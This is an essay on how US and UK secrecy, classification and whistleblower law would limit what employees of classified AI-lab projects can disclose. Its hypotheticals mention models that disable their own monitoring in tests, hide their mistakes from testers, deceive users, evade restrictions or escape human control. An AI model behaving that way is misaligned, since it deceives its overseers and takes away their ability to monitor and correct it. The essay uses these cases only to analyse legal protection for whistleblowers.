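The conflict returned in the 1990s, when export rules classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the rules required a license. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's ruling never became binding precedent.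 The digital rights group EFF argues that controls on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

University cryptographers won most of these disputes, but the NSA's voluntary arrangements of 2026 work differently. In 1981 a professor could decline to send in a paper. Lab employees must follow the pause once management agrees to it, because their contracts give the company control over what they research and publish. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said publicly that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The NSA therefore needs no power over OpenAI's cryptographers as long as it has Altman's cooperation. According to Reuters, researchers at the companies were frustrated by the pause, which had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

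### Free speech for people who never signed

People who sign a secrecy agreement give up much of their freedom to discuss what they learn, but a researcher who has signed nothing has a strong claim under the First Amendment. Courts call an order that forbids speech in advance a prior restraint, and presume it unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher draw from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They doubt that predictions about dangerous AI would meet this test without hard evidence. Their view carries some weight because they regard classifying AI research as sound policy and want to help lawmakers defend it.

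They also distinguish training algorithms from model weights. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them for other people to read and discuss, but it probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. An employee would therefore have a much better claim to publish a paper on a training method than to publish the model itself. Commercial research may also receive less protection than academic work.

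The government's best reply is that it wants to control a dangerous tool, whatever ideas the tool expresses. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does, and one upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. The government could also cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, a 2010 case about a group that wanted to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The Supreme Court let the government forbid the training without proving that an attack was imminent. Officials could argue that they likewise need not wait until someone breaks a bank's encryption with a published method.

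The Holder argument is better suited to export controls than to a general ban on publication. The case concerned help given directly to foreign terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. A researcher who posts a paper publicly is closer to the newspapers that published the Pentagon Papers in 1971. But if the paper contained a working method for breaking widely used encryption, the government could point to specific and immediate harm, and a judge might well follow the Progressive decision. The government would have a much weaker case against a paper arguing that a lab's models are becoming hard to control.

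### Which staff the government could bind

Whether the government can bind employees without their consent depends on what they know and, under export law, on their nationality.

| Employee | What the government could impose without the employee's agreement |
|---|---|
| Researcher on work the lab funded itself | No classification under the present order |
| Anyone who produces or learns nuclear weapons data | Secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act |
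| Anyone who knows of a secrecy order on the lab's patent application | Silence about that invention |
| Foreign national without permanent residence | Loss of access to controlled technology |
| US citizen or permanent resident working with controlled technology | A ban on passing it to foreign persons without a license |
| Employee asked to join a classified project | No duty to sign, though refusal could cost the job |

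The clearance rule the NSA is considering would not fit neatly into any of these rows. If the labs made it a condition of employment, cryptographers would have to apply for a clearance or change jobs. If the government imposed it on everyone in the field, it would need authority it has not publicly identified. A cryptographer who left Google for a university could probably resume research on the same codes if she took no trade secrets with her. To stop her from publishing her new findings, the government would probably have to persuade a judge that the paper was as dangerous as plans for a hydrogen bomb.

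## What could a cleared employee say in public?

A cleared employee who wanted to publish would have a much weaker case than the cryptographer who left Google for a university. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former security employees sued four agencies. Judge Niemeyer wrote that people who sign the government's secrecy agreements give up their free-speech rights to the information those agreements protect.

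### What a cleared employee signs

Everyone who gains access to classified information signs Standard Form 312. They promise never to disclose the information unless they have officially verified that the recipient may receive it or have written permission. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must check with an official before disclosing it. Employees who work with sensitive compartmented information (SCI) also sign Form 4414, which requires them to submit for review any writing, even a novel, that contains SCI, describes activities related to it, or seems to derive from it.

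Both agreements last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. A researcher who spends one year on a classified project at 25 will still be bound by them at 70.

SF 312 also has a clause preserving existing rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, the clause mainly reflects statutes such as a 2012 whistleblower law. It creates no new rights and does not permit employees to talk to the press.

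An employee who breaks a company's confidentiality agreement normally faces a civil claim, which the company can choose not to bring. Breaking the agreement is not a crime in itself, though stealing trade secrets is. An employee who breaks SF 312, the government's nondisclosure agreement for classified information, can also lose their clearance and any income from the disclosure, and the company cannot stop prosecutors from bringing charges.

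The Speak Out Act of 2022 voids nearly all nondisclosure agreements that cover sexual misconduct, but whether it applies to the government's national security agreements is unsettled. Scher-Zagier (2025), in *Shattering the Silence*, argues that courts should apply it to them. He describes the case of Rachel Cuda, who sued the CIA in 2023 over its handling of an assault by a colleague. Her lawyer told Scher-Zagier that he had to submit the complaint to the CIA before filing it, and that the agency made him remove its definition of sexual assault, which it considered classified. A lab employee's complaint about a manager could face similar restrictions if the events took place on a classified project.

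### What prosecutors must prove

No single US statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. Prosecutors most often use the Espionage Act of 1917, according to *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a guide for Congress. The Act's main section covers information "relating to the national defense", even if it isn't marked classified. In 1941 the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly to include "related activities of national preparedness". A model that a lab had adapted for military hacking would almost certainly qualify. The maximum sentence is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

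To convict a cleared researcher who gave a reporter a classified test report, prosecutors would have to prove that the report relates to national defense, which includes showing that its release could damage the United States or help a foreign government. They would also have to prove that the reporter was not entitled to receive it and that the researcher acted willfully, meaning that she knew she was breaking the law. Her signature on SF 312 would make willfulness easy to prove.

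If she describes the results over the phone instead, prosecutors must also show she had reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judges have disagreed about how much this requirement adds. In a case against two lobbyists who had never worked for the government, a judge required proof of a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had talked to journalists, sought the same standard in *United States v. Kiriakou*, and the government opposed it. The judge ruled in 2012 that when information is classified, people with access to it can largely be presumed to know the danger of disclosing it. The judge stressed that Kiriakou was a government employee trained in the classification system. Cleared lab staff receive such training too, so a court would probably treat them the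 same way.

A separate, stricter section of the Act covers classified information about codes, cryptographic systems and the interception of communications. Under this section, prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had reason to expect harm. A lab cryptographer who revealed a classified weakness in a government's encryption could be convicted even if she believed that disclosure would make everyone safer.

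### Why good motives have not worked as a defense

Mulligan and Elsea found that no defendant had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified a leak. Juries rarely get to consider that argument. In 2019 prosecutors asked a judge to exclude evidence of good motives from the trial of Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst accused of leaking documents about drone strikes. Judges had excluded such arguments in earlier leak trials, going back to that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The prosecutors also wanted to stop the defense from telling jurors that Hale could go to prison, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Hale later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 45 months in prison.

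Under these rules, a researcher who leaked proof that a model was escaping its operators' control might not be allowed to tell the jury why she did it. The jury would decide whether she knowingly gave defense information to an unauthorized person, and she would probably have admitted that she did. Prosecutors could decline to charge her, and a judge could consider her motive at sentencing, but neither has to.

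This strictness is defensible because an employee who sees one compartment may not know what a disclosure would reveal about another. If good intentions were a complete defense, every cleared person could act on their own judgment of the public interest, and some of those judgments would be badly wrong. The problem is worse in AI research if Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that an expert could pass on a decisive training method in a short conversation.

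A court could weigh the public interest by asking whether the employee had tried official channels, how much she disclosed and whether the danger was real, but Congress has not told courts to ask these questions. The Act reserves its harshest penalties for people who pass secrets to foreign governments, so an employee who warns a newspaper faces a lesser charge than a spy, but she still cannot defend herself by arguing that the public needed the warning.

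### Prepublication review

Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless awarded the government all his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances. It also required him to submit future writings for review.

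The majority reasoned that Snepp had broken his trust by deciding for himself what was safe to publish. A former officer may not realize that a seemingly harmless detail exposes a source, while the agency can check the detail against other information. The CIA's director had testified that some sources stopped working with the agency after Snepp's book and others like it appeared, and that foreign intelligence services were questioning whether to share information with it. The justices also noted that authors who get approval can publish without fear of liability.

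Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens wrote that the agreement existed to keep secrets and that the book had revealed none. He argued that no statute authorized the government to take the profits, and he objected to the Court's deciding such a new question without full argument. He also suggested that foreign intelligence services might have been worried about leaks of classified material, which would not justify punishing an author who had leaked none. The majority replied that without reliable review, nobody could be sure the next book would be harmless.

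The penalty in Snepp, which takes the author's profits, would not deter someone who posts a resignation letter for free. But the government could ask for a court order covering future writings, and anyone who defied it could be punished for contempt. The author might also lose a clearance needed for the next job. If the letter contained a secret, the failure to submit it for review would be evidence against the author in a criminal case.

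The five plaintiffs in *Edgar v. Haines* challenged the whole review system. They argued that its rules were vague and set no firm deadlines, and that officials could censor almost anything. Niemeyer compared review to a funnel: authors must submit a broad range of material, but officials may remove only a narrow part of it. He and his two colleagues held that this was a reasonable way to protect secrets. The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in November 2021, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*, and the Court declined the following year.

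The NSA aimed to complete prepublication reviews in 25 days, and the CIA in 30. The Pentagon asked authors to submit articles at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30. Its rules also cover contractors who have had access to its information, so the rules could apply to a lab employee who had never seen sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

In practice, book reviews could take much longer. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, waited eleven months for one manuscript and believed the changes were meant to spare the agency embarrassment. Richard Immerman, who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, appealed the cuts to his history of the CIA and recovered about 80 percent of the deleted material, which shows that the first reviewers had removed far more than they needed to. Niemeyer held that a few slow cases could not make the whole system unconstitutional,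 and he did not decide whether any of these reviews had taken too long.

Even a two-week delay matters when an employee wants to influence an imminent decision. If Jacob Coxon had needed the Pentagon's approval after leaving Anthropic, his resignation letter and any prepared testimony to New York's city council might have had to wait. He could not have submitted his answers to unexpected questions for approval beforehand.

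Review also makes it harder to get advice on a draft. A Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires people subject to the department's review to submit material before showing it to a publisher, a co-author or anyone else without authorized access. A similar rule at a lab would prevent a cleared researcher from drafting a joint letter with an uncleared colleague until officials had approved her part. Some agencies also review job applications. *PrePublication Review*, guidance from the Defense Intelligence Agency, tells staff to submit their résumés and gives them approved wording for describing their clearance.

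### Do people censor themselves?

The plaintiffs in *Edgar* described how review had affected their writing. Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence official, said he had decided not to write some pieces and had written others differently. He also said he had accepted cuts to a book when he might have contested them, partly to keep a good relationship with the reviewers. Mark Fallon, who had worked for the Pentagon, said he had turned down invitations to write opinion articles. The court accepted that the rules could deter "a person of ordinary firmness", which was enough to let the plaintiffs sue. But it had not tested their accounts at trial, and five people who chose to sue may not be typical.

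The ACLU, which represented the plaintiffs in *Edgar v. Haines*, argues on its case page that review is too broad because it reaches people who never had access to sensitive information. Niemeyer answered that even an employee without a clearance may learn something at work that could expose a secret. That is a fair reason to let agencies check some manuscripts, but it does not justify making an author wait most of a year for an answer.

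More recent evidence suggests that retaliation may silence people more than review does. In *The Censorship Machine*, Curlee (2026) contrasts the thousands of national security employees forced out since January 2025 with the handful who have criticized the administration under their own names. Curlee, who was a CIA analyst for much of her career, was removed from the White House staff in April 2025. Two days later, in a line for coffee at CIA headquarters, she heard one employee ask another about her plans. The woman replied, "Keep my mouth shut", and added that she had heard the weapons company Anduril was hiring.

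Curlee argues that people stay silent because they fear losing their clearances, and because contractors that depend on the government avoid hiring its critics. She applied for jobs for nine months without getting an interview. She does not blame prepublication review. The CIA's reviewers approved her essay, although it accuses the administration of running a "censorship machine".

Her comparison does not measure self-censorship. Many of those who lost their jobs may have had nothing to reveal or may not have wanted publicity, and she gives no figure for how many spoke out under earlier administrations. Her own job search is a single case. But her explanation fits the rules for cleared work, since the government can end a career by withdrawing a clearance. AI researchers are better placed for now, because they can move to companies or universities that do no classified work.

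### What a former employee could still say

SF 312 protects classified information but doesn't cover every fact about a classified employer. The government acknowledged in *Snepp* that former officers may publish unclassified information, though it insisted on reviewing it first. A former lab employee could criticize military AI in general, discuss published research, and announce a resignation. The table shows how the rules would apply to five statements.

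| Statement | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| "I resigned last week." | Usually none, unless the job itself is secret |
| "The military should not let AI choose targets." | None on the opinion, but an article that draws on secret work may need review |
| "The lab's public chatbot fails this published test." | The company's confidentiality agreement, if the author relies on inside knowledge |
| "The newspaper's account of our project is accurate." | Forbidden if the facts are still classified |
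| "The model hid its mistakes during classified tests." | Forbidden, with a risk of prosecution |

The restriction on confirming news reports often surprises people because the information is already public. Niemeyer explained that a reporter can guess or cite unnamed sources, but someone with official knowledge "lends credence" to the report by repeating it. The restriction would have weakened the Google protests of 2026, in which employees relied heavily on press accounts of the company's contracts. A cleared employee also could not safely correct an error in such an account, because the correction might reveal classified information.

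Staff of a nationalized lab might also be less free to discuss unclassified matters. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, proposed a secrecy agreement for federal employees. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) protects information that includes internal operations and "pre-decisional or deliberative material". At a government lab, that could cover an unclassified argument over whether a model was ready for release. Agencies could choose whether to use the agreement, and OPM has said it could also cover contractors.

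OPM says the agreement would only record duties employees already have, and the agreement expressly preserves whistleblower rights. Critics said it would violate the First Amendment and discourage whistleblowers, and the agency received more than 30,000 comments (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when two House Democrats had just introduced a bill to block it (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

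### Why "I left over safety" persuades less

A researcher who leaves an uncleared lab could write, for example, that its newest model disabled its own monitoring in 14 of 200 tests and that managers released the model a month later. The company might sue her, but it would also have to answer a specific charge. Former colleagues could confirm or dispute the number, and outside evaluators could try to repeat the tests.

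Her counterpart on a classified project can write only "I left over safety." Readers cannot tell whether he saw a dangerous result, disagreed with the lab's strategy or lost an argument with his manager. The company can reply that it takes safety seriously and cannot discuss classified work. Colleagues who know the details cannot use them to support or correct him.

Suppose twenty people resign from classified projects over several years, and all cite safety. Four of them saw evidence of serious danger, while the other sixteen objected to general policy. If they could give details, readers could identify the four. If they all had to make the same statement, a reader who knew the proportions would give each of them a one-in-five chance of having seen such evidence. Real readers would not know the proportions.

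A resignation would be more persuasive if it came from a well-known scientist, or from several members of one team in the same week. Even then, the public would learn that something had alarmed the people who left, but not what to ask the lab to fix. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter drew complaints about missing details even though only private contracts restricted its signatories. Classification would expose every resignation, however well founded, to the same complaint.

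### British staff and the Official Secrets Act

In Britain, employees can be bound to secrecy without signing anything. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants, members of the armed forces and "government contractors", who include anyone a company employs to provide goods or services for a minister, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Staff often "sign the Act", but signing only reminds them of a duty they already have. Mulligan and Elsea note that commentators regard the British law as broader than the patchwork of American laws.

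A contractor commits an offense by disclosing defense information obtained through their work if the disclosure is unauthorized and damaging. Defense information includes research on military equipment. Prosecutors have to show that the disclosure caused damage, such as harm to the capability of the armed forces, or was likely to. The accused can argue that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information concerned defense or that its release would be damaging. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten in the United States.

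The rule is stricter for people who work closely with the intelligence agencies. A minister can notify them in writing that they are subject to the same restrictions as intelligence officers. They then commit an offense if they disclose any security or intelligence information from that work, and prosecutors don't have to prove any damage.

The 1989 Act contains no public-interest defense. In 1985, under the previous law, a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, an official who had sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. He had argued that the disclosure was in the interest of the state, which is no longer a defense under the 1989 Act. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that David Shayler, a former intelligence officer, could not rely on the public interest. The judges thought this was compatible with free speech because he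 could have raised his concerns with designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended adding a public-interest defense, but Parliament did not add one when it rewrote the older spying laws in 2023.

Google DeepMind's London employees would become government contractors if they worked on a project for the British armed forces or intelligence agencies. Google's AI sales to the Pentagon do not by themselves make all of them contractors. But the definition also covers work under an international agreement that a British minister has certified, so a joint American and British AI project could make them contractors without a separate British contract. The Act also protects confidential information that Britain receives from another country, which could include American test results.

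An engineer on such a project who told a newspaper about a dangerous model could therefore be prosecuted in London and lose her whistleblower protection. If she was a British citizen, moving to California first would not help, because the Act applies to most disclosures that British citizens make abroad. A colleague in the same office who worked only on Google's commercial models could still report a similar fault under the ordinary whistleblowing law, if he had found it in his own work.

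## Would official reporting channels protect a cleared lab employee?

A cleared employee who cannot take a concern to a newspaper can still raise it inside the company. They may also be able to go to the contracting agency's inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking there. Other possible channels are the inspector general shared by the intelligence agencies and the House and Senate intelligence committees. The agency paying for the work mostly determines which of these an employee can safely use.

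### Ordinary military contracts

The strongest law covers employees of Pentagon contractors. Under section 4701 of Title 10, a company may not punish an employee for reporting gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a contract, or for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the evidence shows one of these. The report can go to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the congressional auditor GAO, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, a court, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list.

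An employee who is punished for reporting a concern has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can then order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay and damages. If the department denies relief or has not acted within 210 days, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury. As under California's SB 53, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Section 4712 of Title 41 gives employees of other agencies' contractors nearly identical rights but does not create any new right to disclose classified information, so a cleared employee still has to find someone authorized to receive the details.

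The clause on public danger does not mention the contract, and the law does not require the employee to hold a clearance. As written, it would protect any employee of a lab with a Pentagon contract who reports a dangerous commercial model to Congress. A court might limit the clause to dangers connected with government work. If courts don't narrow it, labs that took military contracts gave their staff a federal protection that employees of labs without government work do not have.

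The law protects an employee less when the government wants them removed. A company cannot excuse a reprisal by saying an official requested it, unless the request was a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If the Pentagon lawfully ordered a lab to take an engineer off a project, the lab would probably have a defense, even if the engineer had just filed a complaint.

### Contracts with intelligence agencies

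Neither of these laws protects an intelligence contractor's employee if the report concerns an intelligence agency's activity or if the employee learned the information while working for such an agency. This exclusion applies to a lab employee on an NSA contract, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. OpenAI engineers who moved from the company's current Pentagon contract to one with the NSA would lose the right to a jury trial over retaliation for reporting what they learned there.

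They would rely instead on section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. Some of its wording is broader. An employee may report mismanagement even if it is not gross, and since late 2022 the law has expressly protected reports to responsible supervisors at the contractor. Outside the company and the contracting agency, however, it mainly protects reports to the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees and their members. It does not list GAO or other members of Congress.

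The main weakness of the legal protection for cleared employees is enforcement, which Congress left to the president. The law gives the employee no right to sue. The procedure comes largely from Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Obama signed in 2012. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), the directive was the first to give clearance holders across the government a way to challenge retaliation. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* explains that an employee complains within the agency and, after exhausting its review process, can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review. A panel of three inspectors general can then recommend a remedy, but the agency's head does not have to accept it.

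Some contractors' employees may be protected by neither Section 4701 nor Section 3234. Section 4701 excludes every intelligence agency, including the intelligence branches of the FBI and the armed services. Section 3234 names only six agencies, excludes the FBI, and lets the president designate others. An engineer on a contract with the FBI's intelligence staff therefore seems to be covered by neither law. An engineer on an Army intelligence contract would have to find out whether a president had designated Army intelligence under Section 3234.

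A lab that helped design nuclear weapons would come under another program, which covers contractors doing the Energy Department's defense work. The U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program* expressly protects employees who disclose classified information to the department's inspector general, the FBI, or members and cleared staff of the responsible congressional committees. Employees must get the inspector general's guidance first. The program covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and false statements to Congress, but not of danger to the public, so a researcher worried about a lawful test would have to describe it as gross mismanagement.

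### The "urgent concern" procedure

Employees of intelligence contractors can also take classified complaints to Congress through a formal procedure. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which means a serious problem, abuse or violation in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or reprisal for an earlier report. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

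The current text of section 416 of Title 5, reposted by PolicyRisk as *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, allows an NSA contractor's employee to write to the Pentagon's inspector general or to the intelligence community's. Once the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days after receiving it to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but only after notifying the agency's head and getting instructions for doing so securely. Courts cannot review these decisions.

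In 2019 the executive branch used the law's definition of "urgent concern" to withhold a complaint from Congress. The intelligence community's inspector general had found that the complaint, about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, was credible. The Department of Justice advised that an urgent concern does not include wrongdoing outside an intelligence activity or outside the intelligence agencies, so the law did not require officials to send the complaint to Congress. The administration released it after the inspector general told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed and public pressure grew.

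Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. The concern must still relate to an intelligence activity, so a researcher on an ordinary Army logistics contract could not use the procedure, however dangerous the model was.

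The table sets these laws beside the one on clearance retaliation, section 3341(j) of Title 50.

| Law | Lab staff covered | What they may report | Main outside recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 USC 4701 | Pentagon contractors' employees, except on intelligence matters | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse, specific public danger | Inspectors general, any member of Congress, GAO, law enforcement | Reinstatement and damages, with a possible jury trial |
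| 41 USC 4712 | Other agencies' contractors, with the same exception | Much the same | The same | Much the same |
| 50 USC 3234 | Contractors of the CIA, NSA and certain other intelligence agencies | Lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste, abuse, specific public danger | Inspectors general, intelligence committees | Review inside the executive branch |
| 50 USC 3341(j) | Federal contractors' employees whose clearance or access is at stake | Much the same as section 3234 | Agency officials, inspectors general | Appeal inside the executive branch |
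| Urgent-concern procedure | Intelligence contractors' employees | Serious problems in an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress, reprisal | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Delivery of the complaint to Congress |

### Would an AI concern qualify?

A report that a lab had falsified test results would qualify for protection most easily. If the contract requires accurate results and managers hide evidence that the model fails, they have probably broken both the contract and the law. An employee could report this under any of the contractor statutes without persuading anyone that advanced AI is dangerous.

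An employee would have more difficulty qualifying for protection if the model deceives its testers and the lab admits it. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that researchers have documented models trying to deceive users and evade restrictions. A model's deception is not itself a violation of law, so if the lab reports it accurately and the agency decides to use the model anyway, the employee would have to show mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger.

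Courts have interpreted the phrase about danger in civil-service cases, and would probably read the contractor laws the same way. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, was fired after telling The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Her warning about one parkway was specific because she said accidents there had risen while patrols had fallen from the recommended four officers to two. She got her job back in 2011.

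An AI researcher would need similar detail. A warning that "this model misreports the location of civilians in one test out of twenty, and officers will start using it next month" resembles the warning about the parkway. A warning that "models trained this way may escape human control within a few years" could describe a much worse outcome, but a court might well call it speculative. The law therefore protects warnings about a known fault in a deployed system more readily than warnings about what the next system might do. Many safety researchers are hired to warn about future systems.

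Employees who object to lawful but dangerous deployments have the least protection. If officials understand a model's error rate, accept the risk and have legal authority to use the model, an employee who thinks they chose badly has a difference of opinion about policy, which the urgent-concern procedure excludes. The employee could still argue that the deployment poses a specific public danger, but neither section 4701 nor section 3234 defines "public". It is unclear whether the word includes foreign civilians, who might be most at risk from a military model.

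A broken promise is grounds for a protected report only if the promise was legally binding. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's models in a way the contract forbids, an employee could report a violation related to the contract. If the use crossed one of OpenAI's published red lines but complied with the narrower contract wording, the employee would need other grounds.

### One report from start to finish

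Suppose one of the two researchers in the earlier example, who found that a model conceals its mistakes, works on an NSA contract. She first tells her supervisor, who has access to the same compartment. Section 3234 protects that report if she reasonably believes it shows mismanagement or a specific danger. The lab gives the results to the NSA, whose program manager keeps using the model and adds a warning for analysts. The researcher thinks the analysts will ignore the warning.

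Thirty days later, she writes to the Pentagon's inspector general on a classified system and confirms that she wants to inform Congress. Her wording matters because "The NSA should not rely on this model" is a policy opinion, while "The NSA is giving analysts results that it knows to be false" alleges a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity. Her complaint would be stronger still if the agency had told the committees that the model passed its tests, but she may not know what they heard.

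If the inspector general finds the complaint credible by day 44, the agency's head must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees by about day 51. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days. The committees can question officials in closed session or try to restrict the program's money, but the law does not require them to act, and the employee may never learn whether anyone fixed the model.

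If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the employee must ask for security guidance before approaching the committees. The current law sets no deadline for providing it, so a complaint can be delayed for a long time. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, but senior members of Congress did not see it until February 2026. Gabbard's office denied obstructing it. The inspector general's office had not found the allegations against her credible, but the law still allows employees to take such complaints to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that would require inspectors general to give the guidance within seven days.

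Suppose that on day 60 the lab's security officer reports that she opened test files outside her assignment. She says she needed them to document the problem. The NSA suspends her access, and the lab, which has no unclassified job for her, lays her off. She cannot appeal the suspension if it lasts no more than a year, and the agency can certify that it needs longer. If the agency revokes her access after a year, an inspector general has 180 days to gather the facts. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, she could wait about eighteen months for the agency's decision, and no judge would have reviewed the suspension.

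### Retaliation through the clearance

Section 3341(j) of Title 50 forbids officials to deny, suspend or revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. It covers contractors' employees, who have 90 days to appeal within the agency. If the appeal succeeds, the employee can receive back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. An employee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

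This section's standard of proof is easier for an agency to meet than section 4701's is for a company. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to the decision, the agency only has to prove that it would probably have acted anyway. Reviewers must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. Under this section, the government must let people keep their "government employment status" during an appeal, where practicable. A lab's employees have no such status, so the lab can dismiss them while they wait for a ruling.

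The section applies only to "agency personnel", so it does not directly bind a lab's security officer who sends the government a misleading report. The employee might claim under one of the contractor laws that the report was itself a reprisal, but would have to prove why the officer sent it. That can be hard even when none of the evidence is classified. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. If the company's stated reason had been a classified security incident, outsiders could not have examined it.

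Courts mostly stay out of clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide whether Egan deserved a clearance. The justices considered that decision a prediction about future behavior and left it to officials with the necessary expertise. They said Congress could change this rule, but in section 3341(j) Congress made clear that it was not authorizing judicial review.

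Private employers can also use *Egan* to defeat a claim. In 1994 a federal appeals court refused to review Boeing's decision to deny a worker access to the Air Force One program, because the company was exercising security authority that the Air Force had given it. An employee on an ordinary Pentagon contract could therefore get a jury trial under section 4701 and still lose, if the lab said it fired her because she no longer had a clearance.

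### Clearance removals since 2025

The president's order against the former officials who signed the 2020 letter was the first of several clearance removals. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and he resigned within days. An employee of a frontier lab might conclude that colleagues could also lose their clearances if the employee publicly disputed the president. That August, Gabbard announced she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

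Some people and firms whose clearances were suspended or revoked have won in court. In May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell struck down an executive order against the law firm Perkins Coie, including its suspension of the firm's clearances. She found that the president had punished the firm for its clients and views. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance. Zaid represents intelligence whistleblowers, and the ruling matters to them because few lawyers are cleared to hear the details of their complaints.

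Both judges held that *Egan* does not prevent courts from reviewing a blanket punishment imposed without any individual assessment. That holding would do little for an unknown engineer whose clearance was revoked through the usual process. Ali's order expressly left officials free to revoke Zaid's clearance through normal procedures for independent reasons. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to examine an FBI employee's claim that officials revoked his clearance for unconstitutional reasons. The recent victories seem to protect prominent people whom a president singles out better than employees whose agency retaliates quietly and keeps proper records.

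### How often do complaints succeed?

The available figures are old but discouraging. In 2015 GAO reviewed 62 FBI retaliation complaints that the Justice Department had closed over about five years. The department ordered a remedy in three, or about 5 percent, and the slowest case took more than ten years. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) found that the department and the FBI still needed to make employees more aware of their rights.

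A leaked review suggests that intelligence employees have fared even worse. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that investigators for the intelligence community's inspector general had examined 190 reprisal cases at six agencies. The agencies had ruled for the employee in one case, after 742 days. The government never published the review, and many of the other complaints may have been weak. But even if only one in ten of the 190 complaints had merit, the agencies would have missed 18 of the 19 valid ones.

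Neither set of cases predicts what would happen at an AI lab. Employees working under ordinary Pentagon contracts can go to court, while FBI staff mostly could not. But an employee deciding whether to report can only judge by what happened to other people. In 2010, before the current contractor protections existed, the Federation of American Scientists cited a federal survey in which most employees who had reported wrongdoing or filed a grievance believed they had suffered for it.

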